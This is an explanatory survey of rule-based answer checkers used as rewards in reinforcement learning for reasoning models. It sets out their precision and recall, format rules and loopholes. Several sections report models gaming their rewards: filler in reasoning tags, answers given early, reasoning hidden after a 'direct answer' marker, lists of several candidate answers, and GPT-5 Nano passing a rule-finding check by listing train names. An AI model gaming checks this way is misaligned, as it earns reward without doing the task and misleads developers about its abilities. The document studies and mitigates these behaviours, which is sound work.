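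How a checker compares answers can depend on which software is installed. The PyTorch library's reward code for MATH compares answers algebraically if Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise, it trims the spaces and compares the text, so the same training script could reward 0.5 on one machine and reject it on another.

### Precision and recall

False positives lower a checker's precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. False negatives lower its recall, the share of correct responses that it accepts.

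Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, 600 of them correct, and the checker accepts 516 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The checker's precision is 516/520, or about 99 percent, and its recall is 516/600, or 86 percent.

The false negative rate, 14 percent in this example, is easy to confuse with the share of rejected responses that are correct. The checker rejected 480 responses, and 84 of them, or 17.5 percent, were correct. This share depends heavily on the model. If 900 of the 1,000 responses had been correct and recall had still been 86 percent, more than half of the rejected responses would have been correct.

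Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of three popular checkers on problems from four training sets for mathematics, with GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. The responses came from a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Precision was about 99 percent or higher in every case, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right. Recall was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
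|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

VERL's checker mostly compares strings, while Qwen-Math and Math-Verify interpret the LaTeX and can recognize many equivalent expressions. The average recall of 86 percent that Huang and colleagues quote for rule-based checkers in general is for VERL's checker alone, as is the 78 percent on Skywork-OR1, a more challenging set. Checkers that interpret the mathematics produce about half as many false negatives as VERL's, but they still do badly outside mathematics. On a set of questions that includes physics and finance, recall was 35 percent for VERL, 58 percent for Qwen-Math and 47 percent for Math-Verify.

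### Lower recall for stronger models

Huang and colleagues also found that recall falls as models get stronger. With Math-Verify, recall averaged 92 percent on responses from two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on responses from two weaker models.

They attribute this to the problems each model can solve. A weak model's correct answers come mostly from easy problems, where the answer is often a short number. A stronger model also solves harder problems, whose answers are more often long expressions that the rules handle badly. Suppose a checker recognizes 98 percent of correct short answers and 70 percent of correct long ones. If a weak model solves 60 problems with short answers and 2 with long ones, the checker's recall is about 97 percent. If a stronger model solves 78 with short answers and 16 with long ones, the same checker's recall is about 93 percent.

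This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. The two stronger models also write much longer reasoning than the weaker ones, and they may format their answers differently. If the explanation is right, the same thing should happen within a training run, since the policy solves harder problems as it improves.

### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) shows which forms of a right answer checkers tend to reject. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period or writing a fraction in unreduced form. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative, so no person or model has to judge the case. To test for false positives, the audit also included rewrites that did change the meaning. In total, it used 43 kinds of rewriting and collected 307,420 verdicts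 from four checkers.

Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify. The default configuration looks for LaTeX, and the other looks only for plain expressions. The third was a text normalizer of the kind used for DeepSeekMath, which cleans up both answers and compares the strings. The fourth was a simple cascade that tries text, then numbers, then algebra. (Its numerical tolerance also let through some wrong answers that were off by one.)

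For the main acceptance rates, Xin counted only rewrites that preserve the meaning and that the checker is designed to handle, which left about 114,000 verdicts. The failure rates in the table below also include forms that a checker is not designed to handle.

| | Text normalizer | Cascade | Math-Verify, default | Math-Verify, plain expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, among forms it is designed for | 95.2% | 87.3% | 79.9% | 53.8% |
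| Failed on extra spaces or punctuation ("1/2.") | 4.4% | 4.4% | 37.2% | 50.0% |
| Failed on unreduced fractions (12/24) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Failed on rewritten sets | 100% | 100% | 37.5% | 97.5% |

The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. It failed only when it could not read the answer and returned no verdict, but a policy would still get no reward if the training code counts a missing verdict as 0. Switching between fractions and decimals, as in 0.5 for 1/2, made the text normalizer fail in 25 percent of cases and the plain-expression configuration in 19 percent, but Math-Verify's default almost never failed.

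The text normalizer ranks first partly because of how Xin scored it. It rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but Xin did not count these rejections against it because it is not designed to handle those forms. If all 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites are counted, its acceptance rate falls to about 87 percent, level with the cascade, and the plain-expression configuration's rate falls to about 42 percent. This also helps explain why a text-based checker did well here but worst in Huang and colleagues' test, which used answers written by a model.

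Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of failures in the default configuration and 74.1 percent in the plain-expression configuration. Math-Verify accepted one half written in LaTeX but rejected the same LaTeX followed by a period. Its documentation lists spaces and dots among the things it cleans up, so a developer can't rely on the documentation alone. Xin concludes that most of the errors come from simple text cleaning, which is easy to fix, not from difficult mathematics.

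That conclusion depends on the mix of rewrites. About half of the meaning-preserving rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, and Xin acknowledges that real responses don't vary in these proportions. In training, a checker that reads only what is inside a box would also ignore a period after the box. Math-Verify's default configuration accepts about 97 percent of the meaning-preserving rewrites that remain when this group is excluded. The audit is therefore a better guide to which forms a checker fails on than to how often a policy would lose a reward.

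Math-Verify's results can depend heavily on its settings. Its two configurations disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites that preserve the meaning, and Xin notes that papers almost never report which one they used.

### Right answers among the rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured false negatives in real responses. They had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters answer each problem in the Big-Math collection four times. They kept about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, another common rule-based checker, had rejected. Two larger language models judged these responses, and a response counted as correct only if both models judged it correct.

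By this standard, 38.5 percent of the rejected responses, or about 87,000, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of them by hand and found only one mistake. Big-Math has more than 250,000 problems, so the model wrote about a million responses in total, and less than a tenth of those were false negatives.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the model's answer. For example, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause, and differences in notation were the third, such as writing k < −5 where the key had the interval (−∞, −5). Some of the answers counted as correct are debatable, such as 1.3% where the key had 1.27%.

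Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, using Prime Verifier for the rewards, and had the language models judge the same rollouts. False negatives averaged about 20 percent of rollouts. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for about half of the problems, compared with 35 percent for the language models. So for about 15 percent of the problems, the policy had produced at least one right answer but learned nothing from it, because GRPO makes no update when every reward in a group is 0.

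The checker compares all eight rollouts with the same reference answer, so if it fails to match one correct rollout, it will often fail to match the others too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight, although the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of this correlation.

### A second grader for rejected answers

Xu and colleagues used large language models as judges, but running models of that size throughout training would take too much compute. They therefore built TinyV, a small model that grades only the answers the rule has rejected. They made it by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples of right and wrong answers. TinyV receives the problem, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and outputs only "True" or "False".

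The table compares models trained with Prime Verifier alone and with TinyV as a second check.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
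| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose for their hard-to-check answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The 1.6-point gain comes mostly from AMC, where the difference is four problems.

The choice of graders could bias the comparison in either direction. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, and TinyV was trained on language models' judgments, so the policy trained with TinyV may have had an advantage there. Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks and may have missed improvements on answers it can't parse. The training problems were also ones on which false negatives had occurred, so the gain would probably be smaller for problems with plain numerical answers.

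Developers have to weigh this gain against new false positives. A second grader that sees only rejections can't take away a reward that the rule has given. It can only accept more answers, some of which will be wrong. On Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues measured how much this changes the combined result:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 95.4% | 90.3% |
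| With the 3-billion-parameter xVerify | 98.9% | 95.8% |

The DeepSeek model recovered some of the wrongly rejected answers, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2 to 4.6 percent. xVerify recovered far more with no loss of precision, so the benefit of adding a grader depends heavily on which one is used.

These figures come from a fixed set of responses, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader also did well on such a set before the policy learned to exploit it. Xu and colleagues report no such failure with TinyV, but a shorter run gives a policy fewer chances to find an exploit. Each TinyV run produced about 480,000 rollouts if Xu and colleagues kept the settings of their first experiment. Huang and colleagues' reported settings imply that their policy had produced about 3.7 million by the time its reward diverged from the true reward.

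Fixing the normalizer first therefore makes sense, since ignoring a stray period should add hardly any false positives. An additional grader is most useful when many answers contain words or complicated expressions. Even then, the developer should keep checking samples of the answers that grader accepts.

### Narrowing of notation

False negatives also affect what the policy learns to write. Suppose that three of eight rollouts for the card problem answer 1/2, three answer 0.5, and two are wrong. A perfect checker would give each of the six correct rollouts an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A checker that accepts only 1/2 gives each of the first three +1.29 and each of the other five −0.77. Training then penalizes 0.5 as strongly as the wrong answers, and over time the policy can settle on one conventional way of writing its answers.

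Egashira and colleagues tested this with a checker that rejected correct arithmetic answers if the response contained the LaTeX command that opens a displayed equation. They chose this command because it was common in responses trained with a perfect checker. The policy stopped using the command and, after a delay, reached an accuracy similar to that of a policy trained without the checker's error.

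A more extreme checker rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. One policy, trained from a Qwen model, learned to answer in Chinese. Another, trained from OLMo3-7B, learned to insert repeated English words that confused the detector. Both still had to get the arithmetic right to earn the reward, and both became better at it.

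With real checkers, the pressure is less consistent. The policy is not given the reference answer, so it can't adapt its answer to whether the key for a given problem has 1/2 or 0.5. It can learn habits that usually earn the reward, such as reducing fractions, but some mismatches will remain. This may be one reason false negatives stayed common throughout Xu and colleagues' training runs.

False negatives can also narrow the range of training problems, because developers often leave out problems that a rule can't check. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers, and it scored 53.0 percent on HardVerify-Math. When they used the same checker but trained the model on problems with harder-to-check answers, it scored 58.6 percent. The two sets may differ in other ways, so answer format may not explain the whole gap.

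A change in notation can look like an improvement in reasoning. Suppose a base model solves the card problem in 60 percent of its attempts but writes the answer as 0.5 in half of those. A checker that accepts only 1/2 gives it a pass@1 of 30 percent. If training only teaches the model to always write 1/2, its score doubles. A checker that accepts every equivalent form would give both models 60 percent.

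A policy may lose variety in notation without losing variety in method, or the reverse. For example, it may always write 1/2 but still reach that answer in several ways. Researchers therefore have to compare the solution steps, not just the final answers, to find out whether a policy has lost methods. Egashira and colleagues' experiments measured accuracy and checker errors, so they provide evidence only about notation.

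The two kinds of narrowing can be linked, however. A solution to the card problem that uses counting is likely to end in 12/24, while one that uses the fact that half of the cards are red gives 1/2 directly. If the checker rejects 12/24, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the counting solution, including the valid steps. The policy could regain the reward by reducing the fraction at the end or by switching to a method that doesn't use counting.

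## How models gain credit through format and matching rules

Answer checkers reject right answers far more often than they accept wrong ones, but a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers they accept. It can also earn a format reward without serving the format's purpose. These loopholes exist at every stage of grading: the format check, the extraction of the answer, and its comparison with the reference answer.

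Researchers have seen models exploit format rules during training. Audits revealed most known loopholes in extraction and comparison by testing checkers on prepared responses, without training a language model against them.

### Filling the tags without reasoning in them

The required tags usually separate a reasoning section from an answer section, but a simple program can't check whether the text in the reasoning section is actually reasoning.

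Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Logic-RL*, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ben says, "Ann and I are both knaves." A knight couldn't say this, so Ben is a knave. His statement is therefore false, which makes Ann a knight. The invented responses below all reach the right answer, and a loose rule would give each one the format reward.

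| Loophole | Reasoning section | Answer section |
|---|---|---|
| Token reasoning | "I will think about this step by step." | "Ann is a knight. Ben is a knave." |
| Reasoning moved into the answer | "See below." | "A knight can't call himself a knave, so Ben is a knave. He is lying, so Ann is a knight." |
| Repeated guesses | "Maybe both are knights. Maybe both are knaves. Maybe only Ann is a knight." | "Ann is a knight. Ben is a knave." |

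Xie and colleagues saw all three patterns under their early rules. The policy also skipped the reasoning section, added irrelevant text to its answers, and went back to reasoning after it had answered. Sometimes it filled the reasoning section by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here". (Their list of hacks includes right answers in a form that the program couldn't extract, although these lose the policy a reward.)

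They revised the rules several times in response. The later rules required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, which ruled out skipping the reasoning section or reasoning again after the answer. The conclusion had to be readable and easy to extract, which discouraged putting the whole argument in the answer section. The reasoning section had to contain genuine reasoning rather than guesses or stock phrases.

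Xie and colleagues describe this last requirement only in general terms. It is probably the easiest requirement to get around, because a program can check for a minimum length or known phrases, but no simple rule can recognize reasoning. The researchers call the final reward "nearly unhackable". Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19 to 89 percent, so the strict rules did not prevent learning, but accuracy doesn't measure how much of the reasoning was genuine.

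Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A response earned 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a broken format. Once the model had learned the format, it began stating the answer at the start of its reasoning section, and the reasoning became much shorter. When the team penalized these early answers, the model still gave the answer early, but in different wording.

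Later in training, the policy wrote its step-by-step reasoning before the reasoning section's opening tag and put only the answer inside the section. It eventually moved the reasoning back, though some responses still exploited the rules. All the responses needed the right letter to earn the full reward, so they are false positives only if the designer also wants reasoning in the required place. Zhang and colleagues had not seen reports of models revealing answers early in mathematics or code. They suggest that multiple-choice questions make this more likely because the prompt lists the possible answers.

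Tarek and Beheshti (2025) designed a penalty for each of these two behaviors in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. One applies when too many words come before the reasoning section. The other uses a small neural network to measure how close the reasoning section is in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is". They report less hacking and good accuracy. Comparing meanings should make the second penalty harder to avoid by rewording, but it brings a learned component back into the reward. It could also penalize honest reasoning, since one of the listed phrases, "We can conclude the answer is", is a natural way to end an argument.

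### When a format bonus outweighs an honest attempt

Suppose a policy trained with DeepSeek's equally weighted accuracy and format rewards can respond to a hard problem in two ways. A real attempt solves the problem 5 percent of the time, but it is long and has correct tags only 70 percent of the time. A template response always has correct tags and a wrong answer. The table shows each response's average reward under three rules, assuming that the program can find a right answer even when the tags are wrong.

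| Format reward | Honest attempt | Template response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the answer | 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, whatever the answer | 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1, only if the answer is right | 0.05 × (1 + 0.70) = 0.085 | 0 |

Under the first rule, honest attempts would have to solve the problem more than 30 percent of the time to earn more than the template. In general, the template earns more if the format reward, multiplied by the share of honest attempts that break the format, exceeds the share that solve the problem. If honest attempts never broke the format, both kinds of response would receive the format reward, so it would favor neither.

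Xie and colleagues' rewards leave a similar incentive. A well-formatted response earns 3 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. A malformed response earns −3 if the program also counts its answer as missing. With these values and the same 70 percent, honest attempts would have to succeed about 31 percent of the time to earn more than the template. This may be why the team also needed rules about the content of the reasoning section.

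Reducing the format bonus helps less than the table suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and five have the right format. Those five get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.1. On problems the policy can't yet solve, the reward therefore reinforces only the format.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based largely on the author's own training runs, describes a failure that practitioners often report, in which the format reward reaches 1 while accuracy stays at 0. Verma recommends the third rule in the table, which rewards format only when the answer is right. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, compares this rule with an added format bonus in training. With the added bonus, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated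 without a clear trend. When only correct answers could earn the format reward, both scores rose.

The drawback of this rule is that groups without a right answer again provide no training signal. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) shows why a format bonus can be useful. The task was to write a program that solves a planning problem, and the format reward went to code that runs. The weights of the format and correctness rewards summed to 1.

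| Weight on format | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 0.05 | 52.3% |
| 0.2 | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% |

The paper attributes the decline at high weights to reward hacking, in which the policy writes simple code that runs but doesn't solve the problem. Even so, a weight of 0.5 gave better results than no format reward. The test had only 132 problems, so the gap between weights of 0.2 and 0.5 is 13 problems.

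*PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training for mathematics, also reports that simply adding a format reward often works best and that more complicated conditions can lower accuracy. These results come from different tasks and models, so they don't establish one best rule. A small bonus seems most useful early in training, when the policy fails most problems and needs another signal.

A format reward with an obvious loophole does not always lead to hacking. One reward in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave 3 points for a reasoning section with at least three lines, even if they were filler. Correct responses from the trained model averaged 6.47 lines, compared with 5.51 for incorrect ones, and also contained more arithmetic steps, a pattern that does not suggest simple padding.

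### Reasoning while appearing not to

Some format rewards encourage models to leave out the reasoning. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers train hybrid models to either reason at length or answer directly, depending on the question. One common method gives a higher reward for a correct direct answer. The program often identifies a direct answer by its first token. If that token is the marker that closes the reasoning section, the program treats the response as if no reasoning took place.

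A policy can write that marker first and then reason anyway. An invented response to the earlier arithmetic problem might continue after the marker like this:

> 332.419 − 993.538 is −661.119, and adding 740.756 gives 79.637. Wait, let me double-check that. Alternatively, I could add the two positive numbers first...

Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied this loophole with a reward of 2 for a correct direct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Responses with open reasoning received 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If long reasoning gives the right answer with probability q, the average reward is q when the reasoning is open and 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, when it is hidden in a "direct" answer. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives a higher average reward whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.8, open reasoning averages 0.8 and hidden reasoning averages 1.4.

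The team trained a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward and searched its "direct" answers to three mathematics benchmarks for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Such words appeared in 3.9 percent of answers at step 100, 17.9 percent at step 300 and 94.2 percent at step 500. An earlier hybrid model trained without a safeguard averaged 10,845 tokens for its "direct" answers to the 2024 AIME, almost as many as the 11,976 it averaged when reasoning openly.

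Gan and colleagues closed most of the loophole with a length limit that varies by question. Responses with open reasoning end with a short written solution, and a direct answer can be up to twice the average length of these solutions for the same question. A longer direct answer receives a reward of −2. With this rule, 5.1 percent of direct answers contained telltale words at step 500. The final model's accuracy averaged 41.0 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 37.0 percent for the original, and it used about half as many tokens.

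A single limit for all questions works less well because a direct answer to a hard question can need to be longer than a fully reasoned answer to an easy one. But even the adjusted limit penalizes some honest responses, since a correct direct answer that runs slightly over it gets a lower reward than a short wrong one.

### Numbers in passing and several answers at once

Extraction loopholes concern which part of a response the program treats as the answer. The invented response endings below are all for the same arithmetic problem, whose correct answer is 79.637.

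| Loophole | End of the response | Rule that gives credit |
|---|---|---|
| Matching number in passing | "I first got 79.637, but the sign looks wrong. Final answer: −79.637." | Accept the response if the right number appears anywhere |
| Several answers at once | "The answer is 1401.875, −661.119 or 79.637." | Accept the response if any of the answers matches |
| Box for the parser | "I could not finish the calculation," followed by a box containing 0 | Pay a format reward for any box |

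Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested for such errors by fuzzing, a standard way to test software with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote a faulty checker for simple arithmetic and gave it prepared responses, including 120 wrong ones in each run. Many of the wrong responses contained the right number before a different final answer. Ray then added stricter checks one at a time.

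| Checks in place | Wrong responses accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Takes the first number in the response | 100 |
| Also requires an explicit final-answer marker | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also reads and matches numbers strictly | 0 |

Requiring a marker removed most of the false positives. The check for contradictions removed none of the rest, though it might have removed some if Ray had added it first. The last step removed the remaining 28, so those errors probably came from how the checker read or compared numbers. Ray points out that the count of zero applies only to these test cases. Other wrong answers might still get through.

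Ray also had a simple search program pick responses from a fixed pool of templates, keeping and varying those that scored well. When the faulty checker assigned the rewards, the selected responses earned an average of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15 percent of them. When the strict checker assigned the rewards, both figures were 76 percent. In 94 of 100 trials, two attempts were enough to find a loophole. These experiments involved no language model, so they show that the loopholes are easy to find among prepared responses but don't measure how often a real policy would find them.

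The faulty checker was Ray's own, and commonly used checkers are more reliable. When Ray tested Math-Verify on 40 right responses and 60 wrong ones, it accepted all 40 right responses and 10 wrong ones. Those 10 contained the right value but didn't clearly mark it as the final answer. Whether they deserve credit depends on whether the designer requires a marked final answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

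Ray found similar errors in programs that check tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. A checker that looked only for the required fields accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the field values reduced it to 187. The count reached zero only after the checker also rejected extra fields, duplicate fields and any text around the command.

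Offering several answers raises a model's average reward under any rule that gives credit when one of them matches. If a policy has four candidate answers, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, naming one gives an average reward of 0.2 and naming all four gives 0.8. Listing candidates gains little with Math-Verify, which normally selects one answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used the tactic when a language model was the judge, adding rare diseases to every case to collect credit. They also gave diagnoses so vague that the judge matched them with many diseases.

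To catch vague diagnoses, the paper compares each one with a list of related but wrong diagnoses from the original case. A diagnosis that also matches most of the wrong ones is too broad to earn credit. This works because a specific answer should exclude its close alternatives. A designer could apply the same test to other tasks with short verbal answers.

For mathematics, Verma suggests a blunter rule, under which the program reads the answer only if the response contains exactly one box and otherwise gives no reward. This removes any benefit from boxing several candidate answers, but it doesn't stop a model from boxing an arbitrary number, which the extractor accepts as a valid answer. The remedy is to reward only correctness and not the box itself, so that an arbitrary number gets no reward unless it happens to be correct.

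### Accepting an answer that is off by one

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers lie strictly between 4,999 and 15,000. An invented response might read:

> Subtracting the ends gives 15,000 − 4,999 = 10,001. Final answer: 10,001.

The right answer is 10,000, because the subtraction counts only one of the ends. But a checker with a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000 also accepts 10,001, because the difference between the two answers, divided by the reference answer, is exactly 1/10,000.

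Xin found this error in the audit's simple cascade, which accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when it was below 10,000. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

| Reference answer | Margin allowed | Is an answer off by one accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | No |
| 10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Yes |

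Across all sizes, the cascade accepted 206 of the 1,287 off-by-one answers on which it gave a verdict (16 percent), but the rate was either 0 or 100 percent depending on the reference. A developer who tested the checker only on small numbers would have found no errors.

A policy can't exploit this tolerance with a stock phrase, because its answer must be close to the right number. It could still learn to make small errors. If it often miscounts by one because it doesn't adjust for the endpoints, the checker would reward the mistake on problems with large answers and penalize it on problems with small ones. Xin ran no training experiments, so it is unknown whether this happens in practice.

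The same tolerance is useful for rounded decimals, such as 85.71 for 600/7. A better rule would require exact equality when the reference answer is a whole number and allow a margin only for other values.

### What stricter rules cost

Each stricter rule can also reject right answers. The table lists the main rules, the kind of evidence that the loophole exists, and the right answers at risk.

| Stricter rule | Loophole it addresses | Evidence for the loophole | Right answers at risk |
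|---|---|---|---|
| Each tag once, in order | Skipped or repeated reasoning sections | Training | Answers with a misplaced or repeated tag |
| Length limit on direct answers | Hidden reasoning | Training | Answers that need a longer explanation |
| Explicit final-answer marker | Numbers mentioned in passing | Audit | Answers without the marker |
| Exactly one box | Several answers at once | Training, with a language-model judge | Answers boxed twice |
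| Exact match for whole numbers | Answers off by a small amount | Audit | Estimates rounded differently from the key |

Some of these drawbacks are easy to reduce. Verma's rule gives no credit to a response that boxes 42 in its working and again at the end. A program could instead accept several boxes if they all contain the same answer, which would still exclude a list of different guesses.

Researchers have directly measured few of the drawbacks of stricter checking. Ray's count of false positives at each step doesn't include the right answers lost. In the separate test of 100 responses, a stricter checker that required a marked final answer accepted all 40 right responses and none of the 60 wrong ones, while Math-Verify accepted 10 of the wrong ones. However, the share of responses the checker could read fell from 90 to 76 percent. None of the unreadable responses were right, but some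 would be right in a more varied set.

The paper on search-driven rewards reports that its best 3-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K scored 66.0 percent when answers had to be in the exact tag and 67.3 percent with a more flexible parser. The strict rule therefore lowered the score by only 1.3 points. The drop was larger for a model trained with just three of the reward functions. That model often reasoned correctly but put its solution in a nonstandard tag.

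Strict extraction can also expose a problem that a lenient rule hides. In one of Verma's evaluations, a model used up its 512-token limit on reasoning before it gave a boxed answer. A fallback rule then took an intermediate number from the unfinished text, which made the model look incapable. Verma raised the limit, turned off the model's long reasoning mode, and accepted only boxed answers. The trained model then scored 90.5 percent and its base model 89.5 percent. Without the fallback rule, a cut-off response counts as unreadable, and the developer can see that the limit is too low.

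Some format rules do much more damage. *PrAg-PO* describes one that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer. It was meant to stop the model from writing gibberish after answering, but it led to early collapse in training and much lower accuracy. Xie and colleagues had a milder problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write blocks of Python code that broke their format. They could not fully stop this with penalties and chose a different model.

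The lasting harm from a rule depends partly on whether the policy can learn to follow it. The policy can learn a fixed requirement, such as a final-answer marker, but it can't learn to match the rounding in an answer key it never sees. Developers can therefore be stricter about where the answer appears than about how it is written.

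## Right answers reached without the intended reasoning

An answer checker tests only the final answer, so it can judge every answer correctly and still reward unsound reasoning. The policy may have guessed, or made two mistakes that canceled out. If the designer also wants sound reasoning, such responses are false positives, and better answer extraction or matching can't remove them.

### Guessing

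How often a guess earns a reward depends on the number of possible answers. The table assumes random guesses. The last column describes a policy that solves a question in 10 percent of its attempts and guesses in the rest.

| Type of answer | Chance that one guess is right | Chance that a group of eight guesses contains a right one | Share of rewarded answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 99.6% | 82% |
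| Four options | 25% | 90% | 69% |
| Three digits (000 to 999) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a group of eight random guesses contains two correct ones on average. If it contains exactly two, each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the two correct solutions in the earlier arithmetic example. GRPO then reinforces the guess along with any faulty argument that came before it.

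Over many groups, much of this cancels out. A worthless argument that leads to the right letter a quarter of the time gets +1.73 in those cases and −0.58 in the others, which averages to zero. But training can still reinforce guessing. If the trainer reuses a question, the same letter is right each time, so the policy can memorize it. Training can also favor guessing on hard questions. If careful reasoning succeeds only 20 percent of the time because many attempts reach the length limit before they give an answer, guessing among four options does better, at 25 percent. With three-digit answers, the same reasoning succeeds 200 times as often as a guess.

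Guesses are often more accurate than chance because many mathematics problems have small whole numbers as answers. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, therefore tested how guessable their training problems were. They first left out multiple-choice questions, true/false questions and proofs. For general question-answering tasks, they asked a model to guess the answer without writing any reasoning, and removed the question if the model was right within eight attempts. They found eight attempts were enough to remove most easily guessed questions.

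If a model guesses a question's answer 25 percent of the time, this filter has a 90 percent chance of removing the question. At 10 percent, the chance is 57 percent, so some guessable questions remain. The filter also removes questions that the model can legitimately answer at once, but these would teach it little because most groups would be unanimous. Excluding whole question types is a greater loss. For example, it would have removed all the medical exam questions on which Zhang and colleagues trained their model.

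### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

Unlike guessing, some shortcuts work every time. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied one in a task where the model must find a general rule from examples. The prompt describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write the shortest logical rule that fits all the labels.

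In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the model's answer to the same trains and accepts it if every label is correct. It doesn't compare the wording with a reference rule, because the same rule can be written in many equivalent ways. The answer "train0 is eastbound" therefore also passes, though it contains no rule.

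Helff and colleagues found two forms of this shortcut. In one response, GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed the eastbound trains from train0 to train9. In another, GPT-5 gave a list in the form of a rule, writing that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, which it named individually.

To detect such answers, the researchers gave every train and car a new name and left the colors and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list of names fails because the old names no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. This test needs only the model's final output, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

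They ran it on 1,000 tasks in four difficulty tiers, with one attempt per task. The table shows results for the 250 tasks in the hardest tier. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of accepted answers that were shortcuts.

| Model | Found a genuine rule | Shortcuts, out of 250 | Shortcuts among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | About 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | About 35% |
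| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | About 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | About 96% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 7 | About 58% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion parameters | 7% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0 | 0% |

If only the label check counted, GPT-5 Nano would have solved about 77 percent of the hard tasks, far more than GPT-5. It used the shortcut on 368 tasks across all four tiers, compared with 4 for GPT-5.

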